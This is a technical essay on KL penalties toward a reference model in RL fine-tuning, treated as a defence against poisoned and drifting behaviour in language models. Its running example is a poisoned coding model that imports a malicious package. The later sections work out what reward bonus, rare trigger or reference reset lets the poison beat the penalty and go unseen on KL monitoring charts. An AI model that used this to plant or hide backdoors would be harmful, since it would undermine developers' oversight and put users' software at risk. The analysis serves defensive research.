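# KL penalties toward a reference model as a limit on poisoning and drift in unchecked behavior

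## The penalty, the reference model and unchecked behavior

Reinforcement learning is a standard late stage in building a language model. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text, sample its answers to many prompts, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many recipes also subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the version it started from. Researchers added the penalty to keep training from degrading the model's writing, but it also matters for security because it applies to every feature of an answer, including those that nobody scores.

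A coding model might be trained by giving it a programming task at each step, running a test suite on the program it writes, and assigning a reward of 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. Some passing programs parse a file with a well-known package and others use an obscure one, but both get the same reward. If an attacker controls the obscure package and wants the finished model to put it into users' software, the tests won't prevent this, and only the KL penalty might.

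The *policy* is the model being trained. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses. The *reference model* is the model from which the penalty measures distance, usually a frozen copy of the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began. It is most often the instruction-tuned model, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning stage. A *reference reset* replaces the reference model with the current policy partway through training.

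The *grader* is whatever assigns the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, and the reward model scores the policy's output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, as the test suite does above. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, scores each response against the policy's other responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a reward model, but it keeps a reference model because its loss compares the policy's probability for each response with the reference model's.

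*Unchecked behavior* is any feature of a response that the grader does not score, so what counts as unchecked depends on the grader. A test suite does not score package names, but a reward model trained on human preferences may well have learned to favor some names over others, even if no one intended it.

### What the penalty measures

The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose that on some prompt the reference model imports the usual package in 90% of its programs and the obscure one in 10%, and that after some training the policy splits evenly between them. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, then average with the policy's probabilities as weights:

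0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The measure is not symmetric. Weighting by the reference model's probabilities and inverting the ratio gives 0.37 nats for the same pair of distributions. The standard penalty uses the *reverse KL*, which averages over the policy's responses. The *forward KL* averages over the reference model's responses.

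The difference is larger at the extremes. If the policy imports the obscure package every time, the reverse KL is ln(1 / 0.1), or 2.3 nats, while the forward KL is infinite, because the policy now gives zero probability to not choosing the package, which the reference model does nine times in ten. Reverse KL penalizes the policy lightly for dropping a behavior and heavily for acquiring one that was rare in the reference model. The rarer the behavior was, the larger the penalty. Always importing the package gives a reverse KL of 4.6 nats if the reference model chose it once in a hundred programs, and 6.9 nats if it chose it once in a thousand.

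Training then maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β, the penalty coefficient, sets how much reward one nat of divergence costs. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, gives a fixed β of 0.05 as the current setting in Open Instruct, a public training codebase. With a reward of 1 for passing the tests, always importing a package that the reference model used 1% of the time would cost 0.05 × 4.6, or 0.23, a little under a quarter of what a passing program earns.

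The trainer can't sum over every possible program, so it estimates the penalty from samples. It draws a response from the policy, computes the response's log-probability under the policy and the reference model, and lowers the reward by β times the difference. In the evenly split example, each program with the obscure import loses 1.61β and each program with the usual one gains 0.59β, even though the tests score them alike. This difference in reward is the only reason to call the penalty an anchor on unchecked behavior.

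Without the penalty, the objective scores all passing programs equally. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward alone drives a language model to put all its probability on the top-scoring sequences. When thousands of programs tie for the top score, that objective doesn't determine how the model divides its probability among them. The exact solution of the penalized objective divides it in the same proportions as the reference model.

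Two properties of the penalty will matter for an attacker. First, it discourages responses but rules out only those to which the reference model gives a probability of exactly zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent textbook treatment, notes that language models usually give every token a nonzero probability, though the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. Second, the penalty adds up over the entire response, so a nat counts the same whether it comes from better reasoning, a longer answer or an import line.

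### Where it came from

The method was applied to other sequence models before large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. In the melodies it generated, 63% of the notes belonged to an excessively repeated run. They wrote rules from music theory into a reward, kept a frozen copy of the network, and trained a second copy to maximize the reward while penalizing its KL divergence from the frozen one. Repetition fell to almost nothing in all their variants. They added the penalty because they distrusted the reward. The rules were incomplete, and they wanted the network to keep what it had learned from real songs wherever the rules didn't apply.

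They also trained a control network on the music rules alone, with no term for the frozen copy. By the end, the frozen copy gave the control network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, which is what picking at random from the 38 possible notes would give. The rules checked only a dozen or so properties of a melody, and the network lost nearly everything else it had learned about songs. Over three million training steps, the penalized networks kept more of what they had learned, at least as measured by the frozen copy's probabilities.

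A second experiment in the same paper, on generating drug-like molecules as strings of text, went less well. The trained network drifted toward simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and its average drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42 even though drug-likeness was part of the reward. Jaques and colleagues attributed this partly to the frozen reference model, which already assigned carbon a high probability. The KL penalty is small when the network drifts toward outputs that the reference model already makes likely.

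In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to a pretrained 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. The penalty kept the policy within the range where the reward model's scores could be trusted. In the story-continuation tasks, it was also part of the task definition. The labelers judged style, and the researchers deliberately left coherence and staying on topic unchecked, relying on the penalty to preserve them. When they removed the penalty, the policy produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily", which a sentiment classifier scored as very positive.

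Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed the distance and let β move. At each step *t* they computed

e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_(t+1) = β_t × (1 + 0.1 × e_t)

where "clip" cuts any value outside the range back to its nearest end. If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 13, the relative error is 0.3, clipping makes it 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the policy is at 9 nats, β falls by 1%. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones, each only 24 tokens long.

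A fixed β sets a constant penalty per nat but doesn't cap the KL, so a stronger pull from the reward moves the policy further from the reference model. A controller instead adjusts β to hold the KL at a target. It raises β when the reward pulls harder, but lowers β when the policy is below the target, which makes further drift easier. Ten nats is a generous allowance if it all goes to one choice. It is enough to turn a choice that the reference model makes about once in 22,000 responses into one that the policy makes every time.

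An accident in that project shows what the penalty can and can't limit. A bug in a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the penalty still kept the model close to the reference model while the reward favored text that labelers would rate low. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and overnight the model learned to produce nothing else, however innocent the opening, in natural, fluent English. The penalty preserved the fluency, which no labeler was scoring, but didn't stop the behavior that the inverted reward favored.

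The controller fell out of use. Ziegler and colleagues had already used fixed values of β for summarization, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, and according to Lambert later practice settled on a small fixed β. TRL, a widely used training library, has since deleted its version of the controller. One reason to keep β small is that a larger penalty reduces performance. *ODIN* (2024) tested the penalty against the tendency of responses to grow longer because the reward model favors length. A larger β limited the length, but it also kept the policy closer to its starting point and lowered its win score.

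According to Lambert, the KL penalty remains the most popular way to constrain RLHF as of 2026, but RLVR has moved away from it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that GRPO originally included a KL penalty to the initial policy and that some newer recipes omit it. Many of those for reasoning models set β to zero. In the coding example, neither a grader nor a KL penalty then constrains the choice of import.

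### Two kinds of poison

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) counts as poisoning any attack that targets a model's training or fine-tuning. In the classic form, the attacker plants a *trigger* in some of the training data, such as the meaningless string "cf", along with the behavior that should follow it. The trained model acts normally until the trigger appears, and the hidden behavior is called a *backdoor*. A trigger is optional, since an attacker may, for example, want the model to use a certain package everywhere. The review also separates data poisoning, in which the victim trains on altered data with its own procedure, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model. If a developer starts reinforcement learning from a poisoned model, the frozen copy of that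 model becomes the reference.

For judging the penalty, it is more useful to classify poisons by their effect on reward. A *rewarded poison* makes the unwanted behavior score higher. The attacker might contribute programming tasks whose tests fail unless the obscure package is present, or mislabel preference pairs so that the reward model learns to score it higher. Whether the model learns the behavior then depends on how the extra reward compares with β times the KL divergence, in nats, that the behavior requires.

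An *unrewarded poison* does not change any score. The attacker might contribute ordinary, honestly tested tasks whose wording makes the model slightly more likely to import the obscure package, and rely on training to turn that slight increase into a habit. This can work because the training update acts on whole responses, so when a program passes, every token in it becomes more likely, including the import line. In a finite batch, the passing programs will by chance contain one package somewhat more often than its share. The next batch starts from the shifted proportions, and nothing in the reward pulls them back. This is the same process as genetic drift in biology, where a neutral variant can spread through a small population by chance alone. The attacker cannot control these chance shifts but can raise the package's starting share. The KL penalty is the only term in the objective that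 counteracts this kind of poison.

Some behaviors that seem unrewarded are rewarded indirectly because they tend to appear in better answers. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that, on prompts containing "can you", its better answers tended to mention the word "AI" and its worse answers did not. Given pairs of answers with similar content, four independent reward models all preferred the one without the word. But when the researchers sampled several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, the word became more common as the number of samples grew, because the better answers tended to contain it. The effect depended on how strongly the word was linked to quality. In a further test, with reward models trained on rankings of the poisoned models' own answers, the word's frequency rose from 11.0% with one sample to 33.2%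 with sixteen when the link was weak, and did not rise when the link was negligible.

Picking the best of several samples involves no KL penalty and no change to the model's weights, so these experiments measure how strongly the grader favors a behavior, but not how well a KL penalty would limit it. They do supply a workable criterion for when a poison is rewarded, which is that, on the same prompt, responses that show the behavior score higher on average than responses that don't. The reason for the higher scores doesn't matter, nor does how the grader would score the behavior on its own. By that criterion, a package that makes the tests easier to pass is a rewarded poison, even if every test is legitimate.

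### Four positions

Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty makes training update the original model's distribution according to the reward and otherwise preserve it. Applied to security, this implies that poisoned behavior should not grow if it earns no reward. Hahm and colleagues argue that RLHF cannot separate a bias from the quality it occurs with, so poisoned behavior that earns enough reward grows despite the penalty. The developers of GLM-5, Kimi K2 and K3, and the terminal agent TMax train without the penalty. Lambert, who worked on TMax, defends the trend, arguing that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, attribute the weakness to the reference model, because staying close to a model that imitates trustworthy people does not guarantee staying close to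 the people.

Korbak's argument and the evidence from Hahm's team could both be right, because the argument is strongest for unrewarded behavior and the evidence concerns rewarded behavior. The remaining disagreement is about whether the penalty in real training code matches the one in the equation, whether it has stopped poisoning in any experiment, and whether it also constrains the model on prompts that were not in training.

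## The case that the penalty holds unrewarded behavior in place

Korbak and colleagues' argument uses a formula for the policy that scores highest under the penalized objective. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that depends only on the reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Two responses with the same reward get the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. Training to the optimum therefore can't change how often passing programs use the obscure package instead of the usual one, however small β is.

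### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the policy's probability of giving response y, q(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The penalized objective, summed over all possible responses, is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

The policy can choose any probabilities that add up to one. The standard way to handle that constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, and *Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on teaching vision-language models when to reason, writes out the steps. Add λ(Σ p(y) − 1) to the objective and set the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero:

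r(y) − β( ln p(y) − ln q(y) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for ln p(y) gives ln q(y) + r(y)/β plus a term that is the same for every response. Exponentiating turns that last term into a constant, which has to be whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is

p*(y) = q(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ q(y) exp( r(y)/β )

Lambert calls p* the reward-tilted reference. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces these tilted distributions to work in information theory by Kullback and Khairat in 1966 and Csiszár in 1975, and notes that they give the best available trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

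A zero derivative doesn't by itself prove that p* is the best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that it is. By the definition of p*, the product q(y) exp(r(y)/β) equals Z × p*(y). Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms gives

objective = β ln Z − β KL( p ‖ p* )

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when p equals p*. So p* is the unique best policy, and every other policy falls short of it by exactly β times its divergence from p*. This formula for the shortfall is useful for judging training runs that stop early.

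For any two responses y and y′, dividing one optimal probability by the other cancels Z:

p*(y) / p*(y′) = q(y) / q(y′) × exp( (r(y) − r(y′)) / β )

If two responses earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe RLVR at this optimum as a filter that moves probability onto the responses the verifier accepts without changing their relative probabilities. This holds for every positive β. As β shrinks toward zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model's distribution restricted to accepted responses. The coefficient determines how much probability moves from failing programs to passing ones, but not how it is divided among the passing ones.

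The result does not depend on using the reverse KL. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem for a single update that limits the forward KL from the current policy. That update multiplies each response's probability by β / (λ − r(y)), where λ is again chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. This factor has a different form from the reverse-KL one, but it still depends on the response only through its reward.

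### Checked and unchecked features

The formula describes whole responses, whereas an attacker cares about one feature of them. Let c stand for the feature that the grader checks, here whether the program passes, and u for a feature it ignores, here which package the program imports. Suppose the reward depends on c alone. Adding up p* over all the programs that share a given c and u gives

p*(c, u) = q(c, u) × exp( r(c)/β ) / Z

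The factor on the right does not involve u. Adding up over u gives the same expression for p*(c), and dividing one by the other leaves

p*(u | c) = q(u | c)

The optimal policy's passing programs import the obscure package exactly as often as the reference model's passing programs do, and the same is true of failing programs. Since u can be any feature the reward ignores, the result also covers features that no one thought to look for. This makes the penalty attractive as a defense, because the developer doesn't need to know what the attacker wants.

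The chain rule for KL divergence gives the same conclusion in terms of costs. It splits the divergence into a part for the checked feature and a part for everything else:

KL( p ‖ q ) = KL( p(c) ‖ q(c) ) + Σ p(c) × KL( p(u | c) ‖ q(u | c) )

The first part measures how far the pass rate has moved. The second, a sum over passing and failing, measures how far the choice of package has moved within each group. The reward depends only on the pass rate, so only an increase in the first part can earn reward. Because a KL divergence is never negative, any change in the choice of package within a group, in either direction, adds to the penalty without earning reward. The best policy therefore sets the second part to zero.

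The split also shows which penalty a developer needs. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study of RLVR with verifiers that make mistakes, divides responses into good and bad ones and models training as a continuous process in which a response gains probability when it scores above average. It compares a penalty on the KL divergence over all responses with one that depends only on the total probability of bad responses. The full penalty pulls the mix of responses within each group back toward the reference model's, while the narrower one exerts no pull on that mix. A developer who penalized only a shift in the pass rate would therefore have nothing keeping unchecked behavior close to the reference model's.

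The full penalty also has a side effect in that model. If the mix within the good responses has drifted, those responses incur a larger penalty, which pushes probability toward the bad ones. For example, if a policy imported the obscure package in all its passing programs, the penalty would push down its pass rate as well as its imports of the package.

### The import example in numbers

Suppose that on some programming task the reference model passes the tests 40% of the time. It imports the obscure package in 2% of its passing programs and 1% of its failing ones. A passing program earns a reward of 1, a failing one earns 0, and β is 0.3. Since exp(1/0.3) is about 28, each passing program's probability grows by a factor of 28 before rescaling, and each failing program's stays the same. Z is 0.4 × 28 + 0.6, or about 11.8. Dividing by Z leaves passing programs about 2.4 times as likely as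 before and failing programs about a twelfth as likely.

| Program | Reference model | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, obscure package | 0.80% | 1.90% |
| Passes, usual package | 39.20% | 93.02% |
| Fails, obscure package | 0.60% | 0.05% |
| Fails, usual package | 59.40% | 5.03% |
| All passing | 40.0% | 94.9% |
| All with the obscure package | 1.40% | 1.95% |

Training has raised the model's pass rate on the tests from 40% to about 95%, but the share of programs with the obscure package has risen only from 1.4% to 1.95%. That share rose because the package was a little more common in passing programs, which now make up more of the output. It can't exceed 2%, the share among passing programs, however small β is. If the package had been equally common in passing and failing programs, its share would not have changed.

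Strictly, the import in this example is slightly rewarded, since programs with it pass 57% of the time and the others pass 40% of the time. With a pass-or-fail reward, the formula multiplies a passing program's probability by at most one divided by the reference model's pass rate, which is 2.5 here. No feature can therefore become more than 2.5 times as common as it was. The limit is tight on easy tasks, but on a task that the reference model passes once in a hundred attempts, it is a factor of 100. A feature that is rare overall but typical of the few successes could then become the norm, so an attacker who could choose the tasks would prefer hard ones.

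The chain rule also gives the penalty for importing the obscure package in every passing program. At the optimum, the policy earns a reward of 0.949 and incurs a penalty of 0.3 × 0.695, or 0.208, for its higher pass rate, which leaves 0.741. Importing the package in every passing program would add 0.949 × ln(1/0.02), or 3.7 nats, to the KL divergence. This adds 1.11 to the penalty, more than the reward for a passing program, and lowers the policy's score to −0.37. The untrained reference model scores 0.40.

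The penalty is much lower for small changes. Doubling the package's share of passing programs from 2% to 4% adds only about 0.002. KL divergence grows slowly at first and then steeply as the policy moves away from the reference model, so the penalty strongly discourages a habit from appearing every time but only weakly discourages it from becoming somewhat more common. A small increase is enough for some attackers, because a malicious package in 4% of a popular model's programs would still reach many users.

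### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real runs stop early. A policy's shortfall in the objective equals β times its divergence from the optimum, a result that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also derives. Suppose the run in the example ends with its objective 0.01 below the best possible value, about the loss from one extra failure per hundred programs. With β at 0.3, the policy is then 0.033 nats from the optimum. If all of that divergence went into the import, the package would appear in about 6.5% of programs, compared with 1.95% at the optimum. With β at 0.05, the value that Lambert cites for Open Instruct, the same shortfall allows 0.2 nats, and the package could appear in about 16% of programs.

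So β has a large effect on the ratio between equally rewarded responses near the optimum, even though it has none at the optimum. A smaller coefficient lets unchecked behavior drift further without a visible loss in the training curves. These figures are worst cases, because a run usually falls short of the optimum for many reasons at once. But an unrewarded poison works by using part of that shortfall to shift behavior in one direction.

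Li and colleagues measured this kind of drift exactly in a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters, trained on single-digit multiplication. The task had only 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, so they could compute the probability of every answer at every step. Their verifier gave the same reward to the correct answer and to one designated wrong answer per prompt, much as a test suite can accept either of two packages. In the starting model, the wrong answer made up about 12.8% of accepted answers. At the penalized optimum, it would have stayed at that level for any β.

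They then trained on the verifier's reward alone, with no KL term. When each prompt accepted a different wrong answer, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell to 2.5%. When all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0% over ten runs, but it ranged from 2% to 56%, and half the runs finished below the starting level. With the learning rate tripled, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Shared and separate wrong answers gave different results because every prompt updates the same weights. Training on a prompt that accepts the wrong answer makes that answer more likely on the other prompts, and training on one that rejects it makes it less likely. When the researchers gave each prompt its own parameters, the difference almost disappeared.

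An obscure package that passes the tests on every task seems more like the wrong answer accepted on all 64 prompts than the one accepted on a single prompt. If the analogy holds, ordinary training can amplify such a package even though no test favors it. The network is tiny and the task is arithmetic, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about large models. Since these runs had no KL term, they show the kind of movement that a penalty would have to counteract.

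Li and colleagues point out that in an idealized version of training, where each update multiplies a response's probability by a function of its reward, the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded responses stays the same even without a penalty. A penalty toward a fixed reference model adds a way to restore that ratio after something else has disturbed it.

Chance is one such disturbance. Huang and colleagues analyze a process in which a model repeatedly samples its own responses and trains on them, which is equivalent to giving every response a reward of 1. Each step leaves the parameters unchanged on average, but they prove that the model's expected entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, falls from step to step under a condition on the shape of the entropy function. This result describes mathematically the genetic drift that an unrewarded poison relies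 on. Small updates therefore can't replace a fixed reference model, because an update that stays close to the current policy preserves that policy's mix of behaviors, even if the mix has already drifted.

In the continuous model of *Rate or Fate?*, the full KL penalty pulls the log of the ratio between two equally rewarded responses back toward the reference model's value at a rate proportional to β. A penalty of 0.05 would correct a given drift one-sixth as fast as a penalty of 0.3. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly noise and shared weights cause drift, which the formula for the optimum doesn't include. Huang and colleagues propose a more targeted penalty on drift in the model's distribution over correct responses. In the chain-rule decomposition of the KL penalty, this keeps most of the part that anchors unchecked behavior and relaxes the part that slows gains in the pass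 rate.

The derivation assumes that the penalty is the exact KL divergence over whole responses, measured from the same reference model throughout training. If the code estimates this divergence from samples or computes something slightly different, the guarantee holds only approximately.

The result covers only the prompts used in training. The objective averages over those prompts, and the derivation solves for each one separately. A prompt that training never uses gets neither a reward nor a penalty, so the formula doesn't apply to it. This matters for backdoors because an attacker can choose a trigger that the developer's reinforcement learning prompts don't contain.

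The result also takes the reference model as given, so it applies to bad unrewarded behavior as well as good. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the reference model produces bad outputs with some probability, the optimal policy under a KL penalty does too. Any policy that produces them less often must score lower on the penalized objective. If an earlier stage of training had left the reference model importing the obscure package in half its passing programs, the optimal policy would also import it in half its passing programs.

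### Evidence that the penalty restrains unwanted behavior

Most experiments with the penalty have tested it against behavior that a flawed reward model favors, which is a harder problem than unrewarded drift. They show whether the penalty has any practical effect and what tradeoffs it brings.

The 2024 paper *ODIN* studied response length. The researchers started from Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned model, and trained a reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of rated conversations. On test pairs where people preferred the longer response, the reward model also scored it higher 86.8% of the time. Where people preferred the shorter response, the reward model scored it higher only 39.3% of the time. It had learned to treat length as a sign of quality, so length was a rewarded behavior.

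They then ran reinforcement learning on 7,494 prompts using PPO, long the standard algorithm for RLHF, with β at 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02 and many combinations of other settings. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Vicuna's on 300 open-ended prompts. The win score was 50 plus 100 times wins minus losses per prompt, so 50 meant parity. A larger β curbed length but lowered the win score, because the penalty limited the divergence that improved answers as well as the divergence that lengthened them.

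The effect of β became marginal when the researchers also clipped the reward at a fixed limit. This is roughly what you would expect from the formula, because clipping removes the extra reward for an answer already at the limit, which leaves less for the penalty to hold back.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found the same trade-off in a more recent sweep, which varied β for a one-billion-parameter model learning to summarize Reddit posts with a variant of GRPO. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference model but reduced exploration. The paper argues that the penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. This is true of the penalty itself, which counts every nat of divergence equally. At the optimum, however, the policy diverges from the reference model only in ways that earn reward. The criticism therefore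 applies to behavior that the reward model rewards by mistake, and has much less force against imported behavior that earns no reward.

The penalty sometimes fails altogether to protect against a reward model's mistakes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B with rewards from a judge built on Qwen3-14B, then evaluating it with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. The researchers set β to 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and also trained with no penalty. All the policies exploited the training judge to a similar degree, as measured by the stronger one. The paper adds that Gao and colleagues reported no measurable improvement from the penalty under their own gold-standard judge in 2023. These results contradict the broad claim that the penalty prevents reward hacking, but they are consistent with the formula, which gives no protection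 against a behavior whose extra reward exceeds the KL penalty it incurs.

The clearest positive result comes from *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which aims to do without the penalty. The paper argues that the penalty rules out good policies merely because they are far from the reference model, and proposes fixing the reward model instead. The method takes 64 sampled responses to a prompt, picks the one that the reward model scores highest, and trains the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a reference response while still predicting the human preference data. Repeating this makes the reward model pessimistic about responses it might be overrating.

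To test it, they trained one-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO with and without the KL penalty. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct compared the summaries with human-written ones, and rated the starting model's summary better in 25.6% of comparisons.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
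| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the ordinary reward model, the policy clearly improved on the starting model when the penalty was applied and fell well below it when the penalty was removed. With the pessimistic reward model, the policy did best without the penalty, though the penalty did only slight harm. The best results in the two groups, 40.2% and 40.8%, are too close to rank on one small model and one dataset, but the fall to 7.2% is far too large to be noise. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of the penalty in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, where they also propose an alternative. They write that the penalty can significantly reduce reward hacking but restricts the policy too much.

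A better grader can therefore maintain reward quality without the penalty, but it doesn't follow that the grader can replace the penalty as an anchor on unchecked behavior. The best unpenalized policy ended 114 nats from the reference model. Under the reverse KL, raising a habit from one in a thousand responses to every response takes 6.9 nats, so 114 nats is enough for sixteen unrelated changes of that kind. Xu and colleagues measured whether the judge preferred the summaries, which reveals little about features the judge doesn't score.

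Their second test has the same limitation. The models continued film reviews, and a sentiment model scored how likely the text was to be positive. The unpenalized policy with the pessimistic reward model scored 98.3, against 91.8 for the penalized policy with the ordinary one. But when Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty, their policy produced broken English that a sentiment classifier still scored as very positive, so a high sentiment score doesn't show that the text stayed intact in other ways.

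## The case that a poison with enough reward overcomes the penalty

The formula that keeps equally rewarded responses in their original proportions also shows how a difference in reward changes those proportions. Suppose an attacker arranges for programs that solve the task to earn 0.1 more when they import the obscure package. The reference model imports the package in 2% of its solutions, so the odds of the import start at 2 to 98. The optimal policy multiplies those odds by exp(0.1/β).

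| β | Share of solutions with the package, bonus 0.1 | Share with the package, bonus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 36.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 13.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

With a bonus of 0.1, the package reaches half of all solutions when β is 0.1 / ln(49), or about 0.026. Its share changes abruptly around that point. Cutting β from 1 to 0.1 adds three percentage points, but cutting it again to 0.01 puts the package in nearly every solution. With no penalty, any bonus is enough to push the share past half.

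Only the ratio of the bonus to β matters, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion image generators, uses the same ratio to explain how a policy comes to favor a worse output when the reward ranks it above a better one.

An attacker can attach the full bonus of 1 to importing the package by contributing tasks whose tests fail unless the package is present. If those tasks make up a tenth of the training set and the policy can't tell them from legitimate ones, importing the package raises the expected reward of a solution by 0.1.

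The bonus an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of how rare the behavior was in the reference model. To bring a choice to half of all solutions at β = 0.05, the attacker needs a bonus of 0.19 if the reference model made that choice 2% of the time, 0.35 if it did so once in a thousand solutions, and 0.69 if once in a million. In practice, very rare behavior is also harder to reinforce because the trainer learns only from the responses it samples. A choice that comes up once in a million solutions may never appear in a training run, in which case the bonus has no effect. An attacker would therefore want to raise the choice's starting share as well as its reward.

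Resetting the reference to the current model during training weakens the penalty further. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* shows that training in *k* stages, with a reset after each, has the same optimum as a single run with β divided by *k*. At β = 0.1 and a bonus of 0.1, the package's share would rise from 2% to 5.3% after one stage, then to 13.1%, 29.1% and 52.7% after the next three. A developer who reported β as 0.1 would, after those four stages, have trained with the equivalent of β = 0.025.

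So far every solution with the package has earned the same bonus. When rewards vary, comparing average rewards can mispredict which behaviors grow. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training amplifies a behavior on a prompt when the reference model's responses that show the behavior have a higher average exp(r/β) than its responses that don't. This average gives extra weight to rare high rewards, especially when β is small.

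Suppose responses with a poisoned behavior always earn 1, while the others earn 2 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.02. At β = 0.3, the average of exp(reward/β) is 28 for the poisoned responses and 8.8 for the others, so the behavior spreads. At β = 0.2, the averages are 148 and 221, and the behavior becomes rarer than it was in the reference model. A weaker penalty can therefore make a poisoned behavior less common when a few of the other responses earn a higher reward. This can't happen under a pass-or-fail reward, because no response scores above a pass, so the behavior with the higher pass rate always gains.

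### Rare triggers and KL budgets

With a fixed β, tying the import to a rare trigger doesn't help an attacker get past the penalty. Suppose β = 0.01, the reference model imports the package 2% of the time, and the import earns a bonus of 0.1 on prompts that contain the trigger. Importing the package every time on those prompts earns an extra 0.098 and diverges from the reference model by ln(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats, for a penalty of 0.039. If the trigger appears in one prompt out of a thousand, the average gain over all prompts is 0.000098 and the average penalty is 0.000039, so the import is still worth it by the same ratio. At β = 0.05 the penalty would be 0.196 per triggered prompt, which exceeds the gain however rare the trigger is.

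A trigger does let the attacker concentrate the bonus on the poisoned tasks. If these are a tenth of the training set and look like all the others, the bonus for importing the package averages 0.1. If each of them carries a trigger that the unpoisoned tasks lack, the policy can learn to import the package only there, where the bonus is 1. At β = 0.05, the policy would import the package in 13% of all solutions without the trigger, and in practically all solutions to the triggered tasks with it.

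The rarity of a poisoned behavior starts to matter when the developer controls or monitors the average KL. Suppose a controller like the one Ziegler and colleagues used holds the average at 10 nats. A poison that imports the package in every solution adds at most 3.9 nats, and the controller responds by raising β at its maximum rate of 2% per step. If the policy imports the package only on a trigger that appears in one prompt out of a thousand, the average rises by 0.0039 nats and β by about 0.004% per step. The reward for the triggered behavior must still exceed its KL penalty at whatever β the controller has settled on, but the behavior barely raises β and uses almost none of the 10 nats. With the same trigger, even a behavior that the reference model showed once in a million responses would add only 0.014 nats.

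Most developers now use a fixed β and watch the average KL on a chart, where the same 0.0039 nats would be too small to distinguish from noise. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the broader problem in RLHF, where the quality of the answers falls while the reward rises as intended and the KL stays within its configured bound, so the two standard training curves look normal. Logging the KL for each prompt would help a little, but when an ordinary long response differs from the reference by about 10 nats, an extra 3.9 on a few prompts is easy to miss.

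### How much poisoned data the attacker needs

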